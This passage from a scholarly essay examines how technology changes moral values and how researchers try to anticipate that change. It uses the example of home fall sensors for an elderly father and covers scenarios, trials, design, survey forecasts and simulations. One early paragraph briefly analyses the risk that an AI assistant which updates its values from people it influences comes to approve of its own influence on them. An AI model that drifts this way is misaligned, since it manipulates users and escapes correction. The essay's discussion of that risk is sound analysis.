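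The third premise is the most convincing, and it fits the earlier examples of technology changing what people mean by privacy. The first two don't show that revision would help. If facts about people's choices can't establish what is right, newer facts can't either, and conflicting values still conflict after an update. Spizzirri accepts that we don't yet know whether anyone can build a system that develops in the right way.

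Continual revision also brings back Carroll's problem, because an assistant that updates its values from people it has influenced may learn to approve of its own influence. Developers could reduce this risk by recording what users wanted before they started using the system and by asking them which changes in themselves they would welcome. For example, a man who asks an assistant to help him worry less about his father hasn't agreed to stop caring whether he visits him, even if he would be perfectly content afterwards.

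## Scenarios and trials as ways to anticipate value change

When the council surveyed Marta's town, nobody could have reported values they would form only after living with sensors. To anticipate such values, the council could have imagined how sensors might change the town's moral views, or lent sensors to a few families and watched what happened.

### Technomoral scenarios

A technomoral scenario is a story about a possible future in which a new technology and people's moral views change each other. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed the method in the Netherlands. Boenink (2011) argues in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* that many tools for assessing technology focus on measurable effects, such as those on health and safety, and pay much less attention to "soft impacts" on social roles, norms and identities. Even the tools that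 cover soft impacts tend to overlook that morality itself changes. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, adds that scenarios often describe a future without disputes.

Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, divide the work into three steps:

1. Describe the present moral landscape.
2. Anticipate the moral controversies that the technology could cause.
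3. Anticipate how those controversies might close, and whether people's values would be different afterwards.

The first step can include some history. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, 2010) began a scenario about genetic testing with an account of how population screening and moral views about it had developed together.

The second step is easier than it sounds because people tend to argue about new technologies in the same ways. *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) lists these arguments for scenario writers to work through. Supporters usually start with a promised benefit. Critics reply that the promise is hype, that side effects will outweigh the benefit, that there is a better way to get it, or that it isn't really a benefit. They might say that the sensors will miss falls, that daughters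 will stop visiting, that the town could pay neighbours to call instead, or that there is more to old age than staying safe. Other arguments concern rights, the fair sharing of costs, and what makes a good life.

The third step is harder, because a list of arguments can't show which will win. Scenario writers have to judge which positions a technology makes easier to defend among people who already hold certain values. Swierstra and colleagues point out that the contraceptive pill helped Western women claim sexual autonomy partly because autonomy was already an accepted value. They think the same pill could have worsened women's subjection in a patriarchal society.

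### A scenario about an obesity pill

*Obesity in 2020* (Swierstra and Keulartz, 2011) presents three scenarios about how genetic research might change people's views of obesity. All three assume an ageing, multi-ethnic and fairly rich democracy. They differ in which view of obesity becomes dominant, and only one includes a pill that works. The pill scenario covers all three steps without labelling them.

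**Present morality.** People disagree about who is responsible for obesity. Some blame the individual, who should eat less and exercise more. Others blame the environment, including food companies and workplaces where people sit all day, and want the state to act. A third group treats obesity as a problem of the body and looks to doctors.

In the scenario, the government pays for a weight-loss drug for a small group of patients whose genes make changes in behaviour ineffective. Other people soon buy it online to stay slim, and companies rush to sell similar drugs, which raises the question of who should pay. Moralists object that a healthy weight only counts if it reflects a strong character. They compare exercising to a Rembrandt and taking a pill to a copy of it on the lid of a tin. Critics on the left call the drug a "technological fix" that treats the symptoms of a badly organised society.

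**Closure.** Most people come to see obesity as a disease instead of a sin. People who take the drug only to be slim have to pay for it themselves, but nobody finds a good reason to stop them, since they seem to harm no one. Support for regulating food companies weakens. Many people now regard exercise as a waste of time and celebrate having fun without being punished for it. Obesity becomes a sign of low income, and the narrator remarks that poor people can still eat less and exercise at no cost.

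The narrator lives in 2020, takes the winning view for granted, and even calls the remaining moralists masochists. This effectively shows readers that their own convictions could one day seem quaint. In another of the three scenarios, where individual responsibility wins, the narrator says that only "the weak and depraved" hope for a pill.

The closure is the least convincing part. People could just as easily have come to despise those who took the pill for choosing the easy way out. Swierstra and Keulartz give reasons for their ending, for example that obese people had suffered moral condemnation and so were keen to promote the idea that obesity is a disease. These reasons make the ending believable, but they don't make it more likely than the alternative.

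### Danaher's map of possible values

A scenario follows one path at a time. Danaher proposes a more systematic study of all the values that people might come to hold, which he calls "axiological futurism". An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. In his account it has four elements:

- a list of things that are good or bad, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship
- the beings who count morally, which might be all humans, all animals that can feel, or some machines
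- the relations between these, including which matter most and which matter only as a means to something else
- the right attitude to take to what is valuable, such as producing as much of it as possible or protecting what there is

An axiology can change in three ways. People can add or drop a value, change which beings count morally, or rank their values differently. Sensors might lead the residents of Marta's town to start valuing being able to have a bad day unobserved, give more weight to the wishes of people with dementia, or rank safety above privacy.

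Danaher divides the causes of such changes into intellectual and material ones. Intellectual causes include someone pointing out a contradiction in people's moral views, and less rational influences, such as an admired person setting an example. Material causes are changes in how people live. The historian Ian Morris, for instance, argues that values depend on how a society gets its energy. Foragers had to share food and were fairly equal. Farming societies relied on heavy manual labour, often by slaves, and came to regard hierarchy as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels again favour political equality and have little tolerance for violence. Danaher doubts that any change is purely intellectual or material, because ideas lead people to build technologies, which in turn lead to new ideas.

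To map the possible combinations, a researcher looks for the dimensions along which people's understanding of a value varies. Danaher's example is the work of Christian List and Laura Valentini on political freedom. Some theories of freedom object only to actual interference and others also to the possibility of it. Some object only to unjustified interference and others to any. Two dimensions with two positions each give four ideas of freedom. The same method gives four ideas of privacy for Marta's father:

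| | Only strangers can invade his privacy | Family can too |
|---|---|---|
| Only actual watching counts | An employee of the manufacturer looks at his data | Marta checks the app |
| Being able to watch counts | The manufacturer could look if it wanted to | Marta has the app on her phone |

Each cell gives the point at which the sensors first invade his privacy. The council could use the table to write four questions instead of one.

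The map soon gets too big to draw, because ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, even without considering who counts or what each value means. Danaher suggests using computers for larger maps, and history, psychology and comparisons between cultures to find out which combinations people have lived by.

He also recommends working in groups, because authors working alone tend to follow one technology and one favourite theory. In a structured session, members generate ideas, criticise each other's, and then agree on a shared result. Including people from outside the field would help. The philosopher Nicole Karafyllis describes the case of Oscar Pistorius, a sprinter who ran on carbon-fibre legs. Most sports officials, backed by scientists, thought he threatened the fairness of sport, while the public took a very different view. A scenario about artificial limbs written only by sports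 scientists could easily have missed the public's view.

### Three objections to axiological futurism

One objection is that all of this is guesswork, and that people who write about the future usually get it wrong. Danaher replies that he wants to map the range of possibilities so that people can plan for several of them, not to predict which values people will hold. This is a fair answer, but if a map covers every outcome, nothing that happens can show it to be wrong. A council with a limited budget also still has to decide which outcomes to prepare for.

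Another objection is that people are confined to the morality of their own time. Psychologists have found that readers struggle with stories in which they must accept a moral view they reject. Danaher compares imagining future values to the work of historians, who can work out what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without believing it themselves. He accepts that it is harder to feel the appeal of an unfamiliar value than to describe it. But historians have letters and books by people who held the old beliefs, and no such sources exist for future values.

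The third objection is that predictions about values can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If experts announce that privacy is finished, some people will stop defending it and others will campaign to save it. Danaher replies that all research on the future has this problem, and that seeing a wide range of possibilities might make people less quick to panic or cheer. The second point is better, because a council that published only a scenario in which everyone accepts sensors would be advertising them, whatever it intended. Publishing several scenarios with different outcomes would reduce this effect but not remove it.

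### Which possibilities are realistic

Danaher admits that many possible axiologies are too silly to worry about, such as one in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) proposes a test for excluding them. A change in values is a realistic possibility if nothing we know rules it out and there is some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a mechanism we understand or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world fails this test because nothing supports it, even though nothing strictly rules it out.

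Suppose the council wonders whether residents will come to see refusing sensors as neglect. This possibility is worth considering because it has a plausible mechanism and a precedent. Once most families have sensors, a daughter without them has to explain why, and some people already call parents irresponsible for not using genetic technology. There is much less support for the idea that residents will come to enjoy being monitored for its own sake.

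Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on existing lists of goods. Few of them included sustainability, for example, before the late 20th century. Hopster suggests looking at the main problems a society is likely to face and asking what moral responses they might provoke. For Marta's town, one such problem might be a shortage of carers.

The test may still exclude too much, because evidence is hardest to find in advance for values that are really new. In 1900, someone who suggested that sustainability would become a worldwide standard for judging technology would have had few precedents to cite.

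For making decisions, Hopster recommends starting with the changes that would do the most harm and then checking whether they are realistic. He takes this approach from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely, but Hopster thinks planners should consider it anyway because the harm would be so great. The council could similarly prepare for refusal coming to count as neglect, without estimating how likely that is. However, it would have to judge what counts as harm by its present values, so the confinement that Danaher discusses applies here too.

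*Two notes on Axiological Futurism* (Lundgren, 2023) proposes revising Danaher's programme to focus on disagreements and compare different axiologies. Both changes would suit a town like Marta's, where homeowners' and tenants' values may change in opposite directions, because comparing the two groups would show where they are likely to clash.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem that affects all attempts to control technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't know what its effects will be, but hard to change by the time they know. For example, before the sensors go on sale, the manufacturer can easily decide to keep all data in the home. Eight years later, care companies may have built their services around receiving that data, and families may depend on those services.

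In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) extend the dilemma to values. At the start, people also don't know how the technology will change the standards they will judge it by. By the time they can see this, they have less power to steer the technology. This makes the original problem worse, because even a perfect forecast of the sensors' effects on falls, visits and data wouldn't show what residents would think of those effects.

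Kudina and Verbeek criticize both of the usual approaches. They consider technomoral scenarios too speculative to be reliable, and they object that social experiments, which introduce a technology in a controlled way and regulate it as results come in, give up on anticipation. They propose studying what people say when they first encounter a technology. They did this with online discussions of Google Glass, in which people were already expressing new meanings of privacy. They claim only that this allows a "modest" form of anticipation with some evidence behind it.

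The claim seems right, within limits. Early reactions can reveal a meaning that no designer had thought of, while there is still time to change the product. They are weaker evidence of which meaning will last. People who discuss a gadget online in its first year are probably keener or angrier than those who will use it later, and their views may change once the novelty has gone. The council could read the first buyers' reviews and forum posts about the sensors, but few of those buyers will be 81 and living alone.

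### What a trial can show

Limited trials deliberately give people experience with a technology. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying a technology on a small scale first because a large-scale introduction can be risky and hard to reverse. They also recommend using questionnaires and focus groups to find out how people respond.

The council could invite families to take part and draw lots among, say, 200 volunteers. Half would get sensors now and half a year later. At the start and after a year, everyone would say whether it invades an old person's privacy if a son or daughter checks the data at work. The results might look like this:

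| Share who say it invades privacy | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Families with sensors | 60% | 35% |
| Families still waiting | 60% | 55% |

The waiting families changed their minds a little too, perhaps because of something in the news. The remaining difference of 20 points is an estimate of how much a year with sensors changes people's views.

So the trial changes the values it measures. This is acceptable in research, because the council has to give some people the experience to find out what it does. It becomes a problem if the council then treats the participants' approval as the whole town's. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge rose during the trial, and residents voted soon afterwards. Opponents of such a charge could be right that the trial had worked as a campaign, and supporters could also be right that voters had finally seen what they were voting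 on.

The council could also check for mere adjustment by taking the sensors back for six months and seeing whether the figure rises from 35% back to about 55%. The families should agree to this in advance, particularly the old people, who bear most of the risk.

A more serious limitation is that a small trial can't reveal social pressures that appear only when most people have the technology. With sensors in only 100 homes, employers will still let staff leave early to visit their parents, and nobody will think a family without sensors is careless. The council could equip a whole district to reveal some of these pressures, but a larger trial is also harder to undo, so the council would face the Collingridge dilemma again on a smaller scale.

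For this reason Van Der Weij and colleagues also want designers to keep monitoring people's values after a product goes on sale, and to redesign it if necessary. Engineers originally designed wind turbines with sustainability in mind. Health became a relevant value for turbine design only after people had lived near turbines for some time and studies showed that the noise could harm their health.

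### Design that leaves room for value change

If nobody can foresee which values will change, engineers can at least avoid building today's values in too rigidly. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest three strategies, including adaptability and flexibility in use. An adaptable product has parts or settings that people can change later, while a product that is flexible in use can serve different purposes without alteration. Their example is a thermostat that people can adjust by hand, so a household that starts to care more about saving energy can turn it down without buying a new one.

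The third strategy is value robustness, which means choosing a design that would be good enough under several sets of values, even if it isn't the best under the present set. Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between sensors that send the family a full daily report and sensors that send an alert only after a fall. On a scale from 0 to 10, the full report scores 9 for safety and 2 for privacy, and the fall alert scores 6 for safety and 7 for privacy.

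| Weight on safety and privacy | Full report | Fall alert |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% (today) | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 50% and 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 30% and 70% | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 |

A manufacturer that looked only at today's values would choose the full report. The fall alert is slightly worse today but does better on average, and it never does badly. But the better choice depends on which rows the manufacturer includes. If it expected people to care increasingly about safety, it would add rows at the other end and might choose the full report. Robust design therefore still requires some anticipation of how values will change, as Van Der Weij and colleagues acknowledge.

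An adaptable version would let Marta's father switch between the two modes, but Velleman's warning about extra options applies here too, because Marta's brother could then ask him why he had turned off the full report.

### Is it worth speculating at all?

Some critics think ethicists shouldn't do this kind of work. The philosopher Seth Lazar has answered them in a defence of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify the moral problems of a technology early enough to influence it. Lazar is writing about AI, but critics made similar complaints about work on nanotechnology in the 2000s.

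Two of the complaints are moral. Ethicists who take a company's promises seriously may help to advertise its products, and those who worry about future harms may draw attention away from present ones. Lazar replies that making a conditional claim, such as "if a system could do this, then that might follow", doesn't mean endorsing anyone's marketing. He also doubts that the total amount of attention is fixed. Whether concern about one problem reduces concern about another is an empirical question, and future harms may turn out to be worse than present ones.

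The other complaints are that ethicists often write as if a technology's properties alone determined its effects, and that they have a poor record of prediction. Lazar largely accepts these complaints and proposes that ethicists stay within what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the futures we can understand reasonably well from today's technology and institutions. He wants them to look there for particular features that make good or bad outcomes more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For the sensors, this would mean pointing out that sending data to the manufacturer makes the data easier to sell, rather than predicting that privacy will end.

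Lazar's example of success is research on bias in machine learning. Researchers warned early on that automated decisions could discriminate against minorities, and they developed ways to reduce the problem. He thinks this is why the harm so far has been smaller than people might have expected from the warnings. He may well be right, but the harm could also be smaller because the warnings were exaggerated. To tell which explanation is correct, someone would have to compare places where people acted on the warnings with places where they didn't.

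His method also works best when institutions stay roughly as they are, so it is less useful for large changes in values. Lazar considers this problem for AI that would transform every part of society. He thinks such AI may still fall within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies, but he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. In case they are right, he suggests, among other things, identifying which assumptions of present moral theories would fail. For example, many theories assume that all persons have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another.

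### Have scenarios been accurate?

There is little evidence on whether technomoral scenarios anticipate value change correctly, because the people who write them rarely treat them as forecasts to check. *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, a plan for research in this field, did aim to "plausibly predict future moral controversies", provided it was fairly clear what the technology would be able to do. Swierstra and colleagues, by contrast, say the future is impossible to predict.

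The obesity scenarios can be roughly checked, since effective weight-loss drugs did arrive. American regulators approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017, as Ozempic, and for weight loss in 2021, as Wegovy. As in the pill scenario, a treatment for one group of patients became a treatment for a much larger one. An objection very close to the scenario's complaint about a technological fix has also appeared. In *Weighty matters*, Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) object that presenting such drugs as the solution to a problem that society produces makes structural reforms seem less urgent.

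This match is weak evidence that scenarios can anticipate value change. Swierstra and Keulartz wrote three scenarios with different outcomes, only one of which includes such a pill, so one of them was likely to resemble later events. The argument about technological fixes was also old, and predicting that people will repeat it is much easier than predicting that they will change their values. In the boldest part of the scenario, most people stop seeing obesity as a moral failing, and an objection from two ethicists can't show whether that has happened. A proper check would use surveys from before and after the drugs arrived and score all three scenarios against a forecast that nothing changes.

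Scenarios can be useful without being accurate. Swierstra and colleagues mention that European distrust of genetically modified crops surprised policymakers. A scenario might have prompted them to arrange a public debate before the crops arrived, even if it had got the details wrong. Scenarios can also show whether a plan depends on one future. The council has a good reason to adopt a rule requiring old people's consent to sensors now if the rule looks sensible both in a story where everyone welcomes the sensors and in one where refusing them counts as neglect.

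Scenarios can also improve the survey. Someone writing a story about Marta's father might imagine him staying in bed all morning because he feels low, and getting up only because he knows his daughter will see. The council could then ask residents whether an old person should be able to have a bad day without the family knowing. Their answers wouldn't show what they will think in eight years, but would at least give the council a first measurement to compare with later ones.

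## Statistical forecasts and simulations of value change

Scenario writers rarely make forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. Some social scientists do, and a few of their published forecasts are old enough to check. Others have built computer models of how values change. If the council wanted to estimate how many residents will object to sensors eight years from now, it would probably try one of these methods.

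### Inglehart's forecast of 1971

In 1970, interviewers in six West European countries asked people which goals they considered most important. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart called people "materialists" if they chose goals such as maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and "post-materialists" if they chose goals such as freedom of speech and more say in government decisions. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25.

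In 1971 Inglehart suggested that the gap in priorities between younger and older Europeans reflected a lasting generational change. He explains his reasoning in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008). People give priority to what they lack, and their basic values largely settle before adulthood. Europeans born after the Second World War grew up taking survival for granted, so they gave it less priority than their elders did. They would keep these priorities as they aged, and the whole society would shift as they replaced older generations.

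But a gap between young and old in a single survey can have other causes. An age effect is a change in people as they get older. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A period effect is a change that affects everyone at once, such as a recession. Suppose Marta's town has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old residents, and 60% of the young, 40% of the middle-aged and 20% of the old approve of sensors. The table shows what the council might find a generation later, when everyone has moved up one group.

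| Age group | Today | Later, if the gap is an age effect | Later, if it is a cohort effect | Later, with an age effect and a 10-point period effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Middle-aged | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Old | 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 53% | 50% |

Inglehart's forecast assumed a cohort effect. To test this, he combined surveys from 1970 to 2006 and followed groups of people born in the same years. High inflation temporarily made every group more materialist, but none became more materialist overall as it aged. In the early 1970s there were four materialists for every post-materialist in the six countries, and by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists went from three times as numerous as post-materialists to half as numerous.

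The forecast was right about the direction of change over 35 years, which is impressive, but it depended on the economy. West Europeans born after 1965 are no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before them, and Inglehart blames rising inequality, unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. This fits his theory, but anyone using it in 1971 to forecast the values of people born in 1980 would first have needed to forecast the economy they would grow up in.

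The cohort analysis is also less conclusive than it looks, because age is always the survey year minus the birth year. If ageing made people steadily more materialist while changing conditions made everyone steadily less so, the two effects could cancel out, and each cohort would seem stable. Inglehart's best evidence against this comes from poor countries with little economic growth, where young and old hold much the same values, so ageing alone doesn't seem to produce the gap between young and old elsewhere. Researchers have also long disputed what the survey questions measure. The political scientist Scott Flanagan argued from 1979 onwards that they mix economic concerns with attitudes to authority.

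*Exploring the Unknown* (2011), a later paper in the same research tradition, makes a riskier kind of forecast. It predicts where each country likely to take part in the 2005–2006 World Values Survey would stand on two broad cultural dimensions. This tests whether a theory can predict a country's position, which is easier than predicting change because the position of a country that hardly moves is easy to predict.

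### Did people change their minds?

Some opinions change too quickly for generational replacement to explain. In 1981, 44% of people in five West European countries said that homosexuality was never justifiable. The figure was 75% among those aged 65 or over and 34% among those under 25. By 2006 the overall figure was 21%.

Many people must have changed their minds between 1981 and 2006, and Inglehart accepts that generational replacement wasn't the only cause of the change. People who were already adults in 1981 still made up roughly half of all adults in 2006. If none of them had changed their minds, at least 34% of them would still have given this answer, making up 17 of the 21 percentage points recorded that year. Only about 8% of younger adults could then have given it, and that share would have to be even lower because most of the older group started well above 34%.

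*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, by Jansson and Strimling (2025), makes the same point about the United States, where opinion on many moral issues has changed too fast for differences between generations to fully explain the change. Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think arguments explain the rest of it.

### The moral-argument model

Their theory starts from research on which moral arguments people find relevant. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. If one side of an issue has better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, it can win over both liberals and conservatives, while its opponents can win over mostly conservatives. Opinion should therefore drift towards the side with these better arguments, which the researchers call the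 argument advantage.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, turn this into a simulation. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and let *m* be the share in the whole population. At each step, people sometimes hear an argument from someone else. The shares then change by

liberals: *k* [(1 − *l*) *m* − (1 − *a*) *l* (1 − *m*)]

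conservatives: *k* (*m* − *c*)

Here *k* combines how often people hear arguments with how easily arguments sway them, and *a* is the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1. The first part of the liberal formula counts people who switch to the advantaged opinion, and the second counts those who leave it.

Suppose both groups start at 50%, half the population is liberal, *k* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.4. Liberals gain 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.01, which takes them to 51%. Conservatives stay at 50% because they hear equally many arguments from each side and find them equally convincing. At the next step the population average is 50.5%, so conservatives hear slightly more from the advantaged side and rise to 50.05%. They continue to move in the same direction as liberals but lag behind them. The process is faster in a society with more liberals.

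To measure the advantage on a real issue, researchers ask people which general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", they would use for their own position and which ones they think their opponents would use. For home sensors, the results might look like this:

| Kind of argument | Share who pick it in favour of sensors | Share who pick it against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 70% | 20% | +0.50 |
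| Fairness | 10% | 20% | −0.10 |
| Liberty | 25% | 65% | −0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.00 |

Neither side has an advantage, so the model would forecast little or no change. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* compares two real cases, gay rights and euthanasia. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the arguments for them concern fairness, while the arguments against them concern authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

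### How well the argument forecasts have done

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, use the advantage, *A*, to forecast the share of people who hold an opinion:

log odds later = log odds now + (*α* + *βA*) × time

Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimate *α* and *β* from past trends on many issues at once, so they can forecast an issue with no history of its own.

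They first tested the method on past data, using 63 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that normally runs every two years. They used opinion data only up to 2010 to forecast opinions in 2018. Converted into percentage points, the typical error was about 4.5 for the argument forecast, 5.3 for a projection of past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. This test slightly favors the argument forecast because the researchers measured the arguments years after 2010. By then, people may have learned which arguments to give from the side that was already winning.

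For a stronger test, the researchers published forecasts for 102 opinions before seeing the next survey's data. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021, and it covered 60 of the 102 opinions.

| Forecast for 2021 | Typical error, in points | Right about the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 5.4 | 68% |
| Past trends | 5.4 | 60% |
| No change | 5.7 | – |

The argument forecast beat the assumption of no change by a small but statistically significant margin of about 0.3 points. Even that is better than many experts manage. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast social trends a year ahead and were, on average, no more accurate than simple statistical models.

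The 2021 survey was hard to forecast. The pandemic had forced a switch from personal interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The killing of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had also affected opinion on race, policing and free speech. Leaving out 14 questions connected with these events raised the share of correctly forecast directions from 68% to 76%. But Strimling and colleagues had not planned to leave them out. Unexpected events will affect future surveys too, so a council needs to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be when they are included.

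Two studies provide more evidence that the theory fits the past. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends across 35 American policies. The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues used surveys from 94 societies on 33 issues and found a correlation of 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest, at a rate that would take an opinion from 50% to about 66% in ten years. Change was faster in societies that rely more on harm and fairness, which could help explain how countries move in the same direction and still grow apart.

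Researchers have also tested the mechanism on individuals. Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues, and the results support the idea that arguments about harm and fairness persuade more widely. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results.

Since 2022, however, American opinion has moved backwards on the theory's best example. Gallup (2026) found that 65% of Americans support legal same-sex marriage, down from 71% in 2022, and that 62% consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, also down from 71%. A defender of the theory can reply that events cause temporary swings but arguments win in the long run. This may be right, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if any interruption counts as temporary. The 2022 forecasts run to 2030, so later surveys should help settle whether this decline is temporary.

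### What happens when technology changes the arguments

Most of the 60 questions in the 2021 test were about old disputes such as free speech, abortion, capital punishment and the treatment of women, and none concerned an issue that a technology had just created. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Strimling works, suggests applying the method to digitalisation and to issues without historical data. The method could produce a forecast for sensors, but the 2021 test is little evidence of how accurate that forecast would be.

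These forecasts may fail because the theory treats the arguments about an issue as fixed, and technology often changes them. The danger of pregnancy was once a strong harm argument against sex before marriage, and better contraception weakened it. In the sensor example, suppose false alarms become common and the share of people who pick harm as an argument for sensors falls from 70% to 40%. The average drops from 0 to −0.10, and the model forecasts that opinion will turn against sensors. To get this forecast in advance, the council would have needed to foresee the false alarms.

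The biggest failure in the 2025 study may have a similar cause. Arguments about fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this has fallen. Strimling and his colleagues suggest that their theory missed the effect of rising immigration because it doesn't account for changing circumstances. It could miss the effects of a new technology for the same reason.

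Opinion about technologies can also change after a long stable period. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the shares of Americans who consider birth control and animal cloning morally acceptable fell to record lows of 83% and 27% in 2026, after staying fairly steady for most of the time Gallup had asked about them. A forecast that projected the past trend would have missed both declines.

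### Cross-impact balances

If new circumstances can change people's values, a forecaster has to consider several things at once. Cross-impact balances are a method for finding combinations of circumstances that could last. Researchers use it when they know roughly what influences what but can't write reliable equations for it. The method has three steps:

1. List the factors that matter and the possible states of each one.
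2. Score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.
3. Go through every combination of states and add up the scores that each state receives from the others. Keep a combination only if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total.

This example uses three statements about Marta's town, each either true or false. The invented scores below show how strongly each statement on the left promotes the one at the top. If the statement on the left is false, the sign of its score reverses.

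| | Most families use sensors | Refusing them looks like neglect | Privacy matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most families use sensors | – | +2 | −1 |
| Refusing them looks like neglect | +1 | – | 0 |
| Privacy matters a lot | −2 | −1 | – |

Suppose most families use sensors, refusing them looks like neglect, and people care little about privacy. Sensor use receives +1 from the view that refusal is neglect and +2 from the low concern for privacy, a total of +3. The view that refusal is neglect receives +2 and +1, also a total of +3. Concern for privacy receives −1, so it stays low. The combination is consistent because the scores support all three assumptions.

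The opposite combination, with few sensors, no stigma and high concern for privacy, is also consistent. The other six combinations are inconsistent. For example, if most families use sensors and concern for privacy is high, that concern receives −1, so it should fall.

The town therefore has two stable futures, and the method gives no probability for either. The result also depends heavily on the scores, and a disagreement about one of them can determine whether the town has any stable future. If widespread use made people more worried about privacy, the −1 in the top row would become +1, and none of the eight combinations would be consistent. Widespread use would raise concern for privacy, which would push use down until concern fell and use rose again.

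### Voice assistants and gene drives

de Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, applied the method to two real technologies. For each one, they worked with a single expert to choose the factors and discuss the scores.

In the first study, researchers asked whether people with a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, will feel responsible for telling visitors about it. They called this sense of responsibility "sociality". Ten factors, including privacy, sociality, regulation and etiquette, gave 5,184 combinations, of which only 12 were consistent. In six of them, the government enforces privacy rules at least moderately, manufacturers offer better privacy settings, and both privacy and sociality become less important. In the other six, enforcement is weak and both values stay important. The difference matters to designers because a button that announces the device to guests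 is much more useful in the second case.

The second study was about gene drives, which spread altered genes through a wild population. They could reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria but might also damage ecosystems. The researchers found 36 consistent combinations in eight groups. Public health, ecological stability or both remained important in all of them, so companies that invest in gene drives should expect the technology to remain contentious.

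These results are useful mainly for showing what a set of assumptions implies. A person can't hold 5,184 combinations in mind, and people who write scenarios may favour the ones they hope for. But the study assumes that a value becomes important when many problems are associated with it. People can also get used to a problem and stop caring, which would give a third future for voice assistants, with weak enforcement and little concern for privacy.

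de Wildt and Schweizer accept that the method is at best suggestive as a way of predicting. It can change how important a value is, but it can't come up with a value that nobody put on the list. It also treats a society rather like one average person, so homeowners and tenants who move in opposite directions would disappear from the results.

### Simulated societies

An agent-based model simulates many individuals, or agents, who follow rules and affect one another, rather than one average person. *Changing Values, Changing Technologies* (Vetter 2021), a report on a conference in Delft, describes a model of value change built by Tristan de Wildt and Ibo van de Poel. The model's main components are needs, technologies, values and moral problems. When a technology causes a problem, the simulated society has to negotiate a response. The researchers could vary how readily a society adopts values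 and how much it likes innovation, and compare the results.

This follows van de Poel's view of values as tools for dealing with moral problems. A simulation can show that the idea is coherent. If agents who follow these rules develop new values when old ones fail, the rules are enough to make new values emerge, at least in a computer. A run in which no new values emerged would reveal a gap in the theory.

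The model can't show that real societies work this way, since quite different rules might produce the same pattern. Vetter liked the model but wondered what practical lessons anyone could draw from it. One test would be to give the model the conditions of, say, 1950, set its rules without looking at later events, and see whether something like sustainability appears at about the right time, in some runs but not all. Even then, the modeller would know what happened after 1950 and would find it hard to keep that knowledge out of the rules.

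### Tracing values in texts

Historical records of values would help with such a test, and researchers have started to extract them from large collections of text. De Wildt, van de Poel and Emile Chappin used topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Such a model might find that "curtains", "neighbours" and "window" often appear together in older articles about privacy, and "consent", "data" and "tracking" in newer ones. A researcher can then count the documents that use each group each year to date the change in what people mean by privacy.

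According to de Wildt and Schweizer's summary of the results, the values people discuss in connection with a technology typically shift over its lifetime from functional and economic ones to moral and social ones. This could serve as a forecasting rule. Applied to sensors, it implies that early articles will discuss accuracy and price, and later ones dignity and loneliness. The rule could be tested by writing down such predictions for ten new technologies today and counting how many have come true in ten years.

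Text can show that a discussion changed and when, but it is much weaker evidence of what most people think. Engineers, academics and journalists will write most articles about home sensors. A rise in articles about dignity could mean that people care more about it, or only that a funding agency does. Article counts also don't explain the shift, and the researchers have not fully tested their own explanations.

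### Language models as records of past values

A language model trained on the writing of one period tends to reproduce views that were common in it, so researchers can question it much as they would a survey respondent. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, which includes 18 language models trained on text from nine centuries. One of its tasks is to predict later values from earlier ones. The models reflect the bias of the written record, which for most of that time came from a small, educated and mostly male part of the population.

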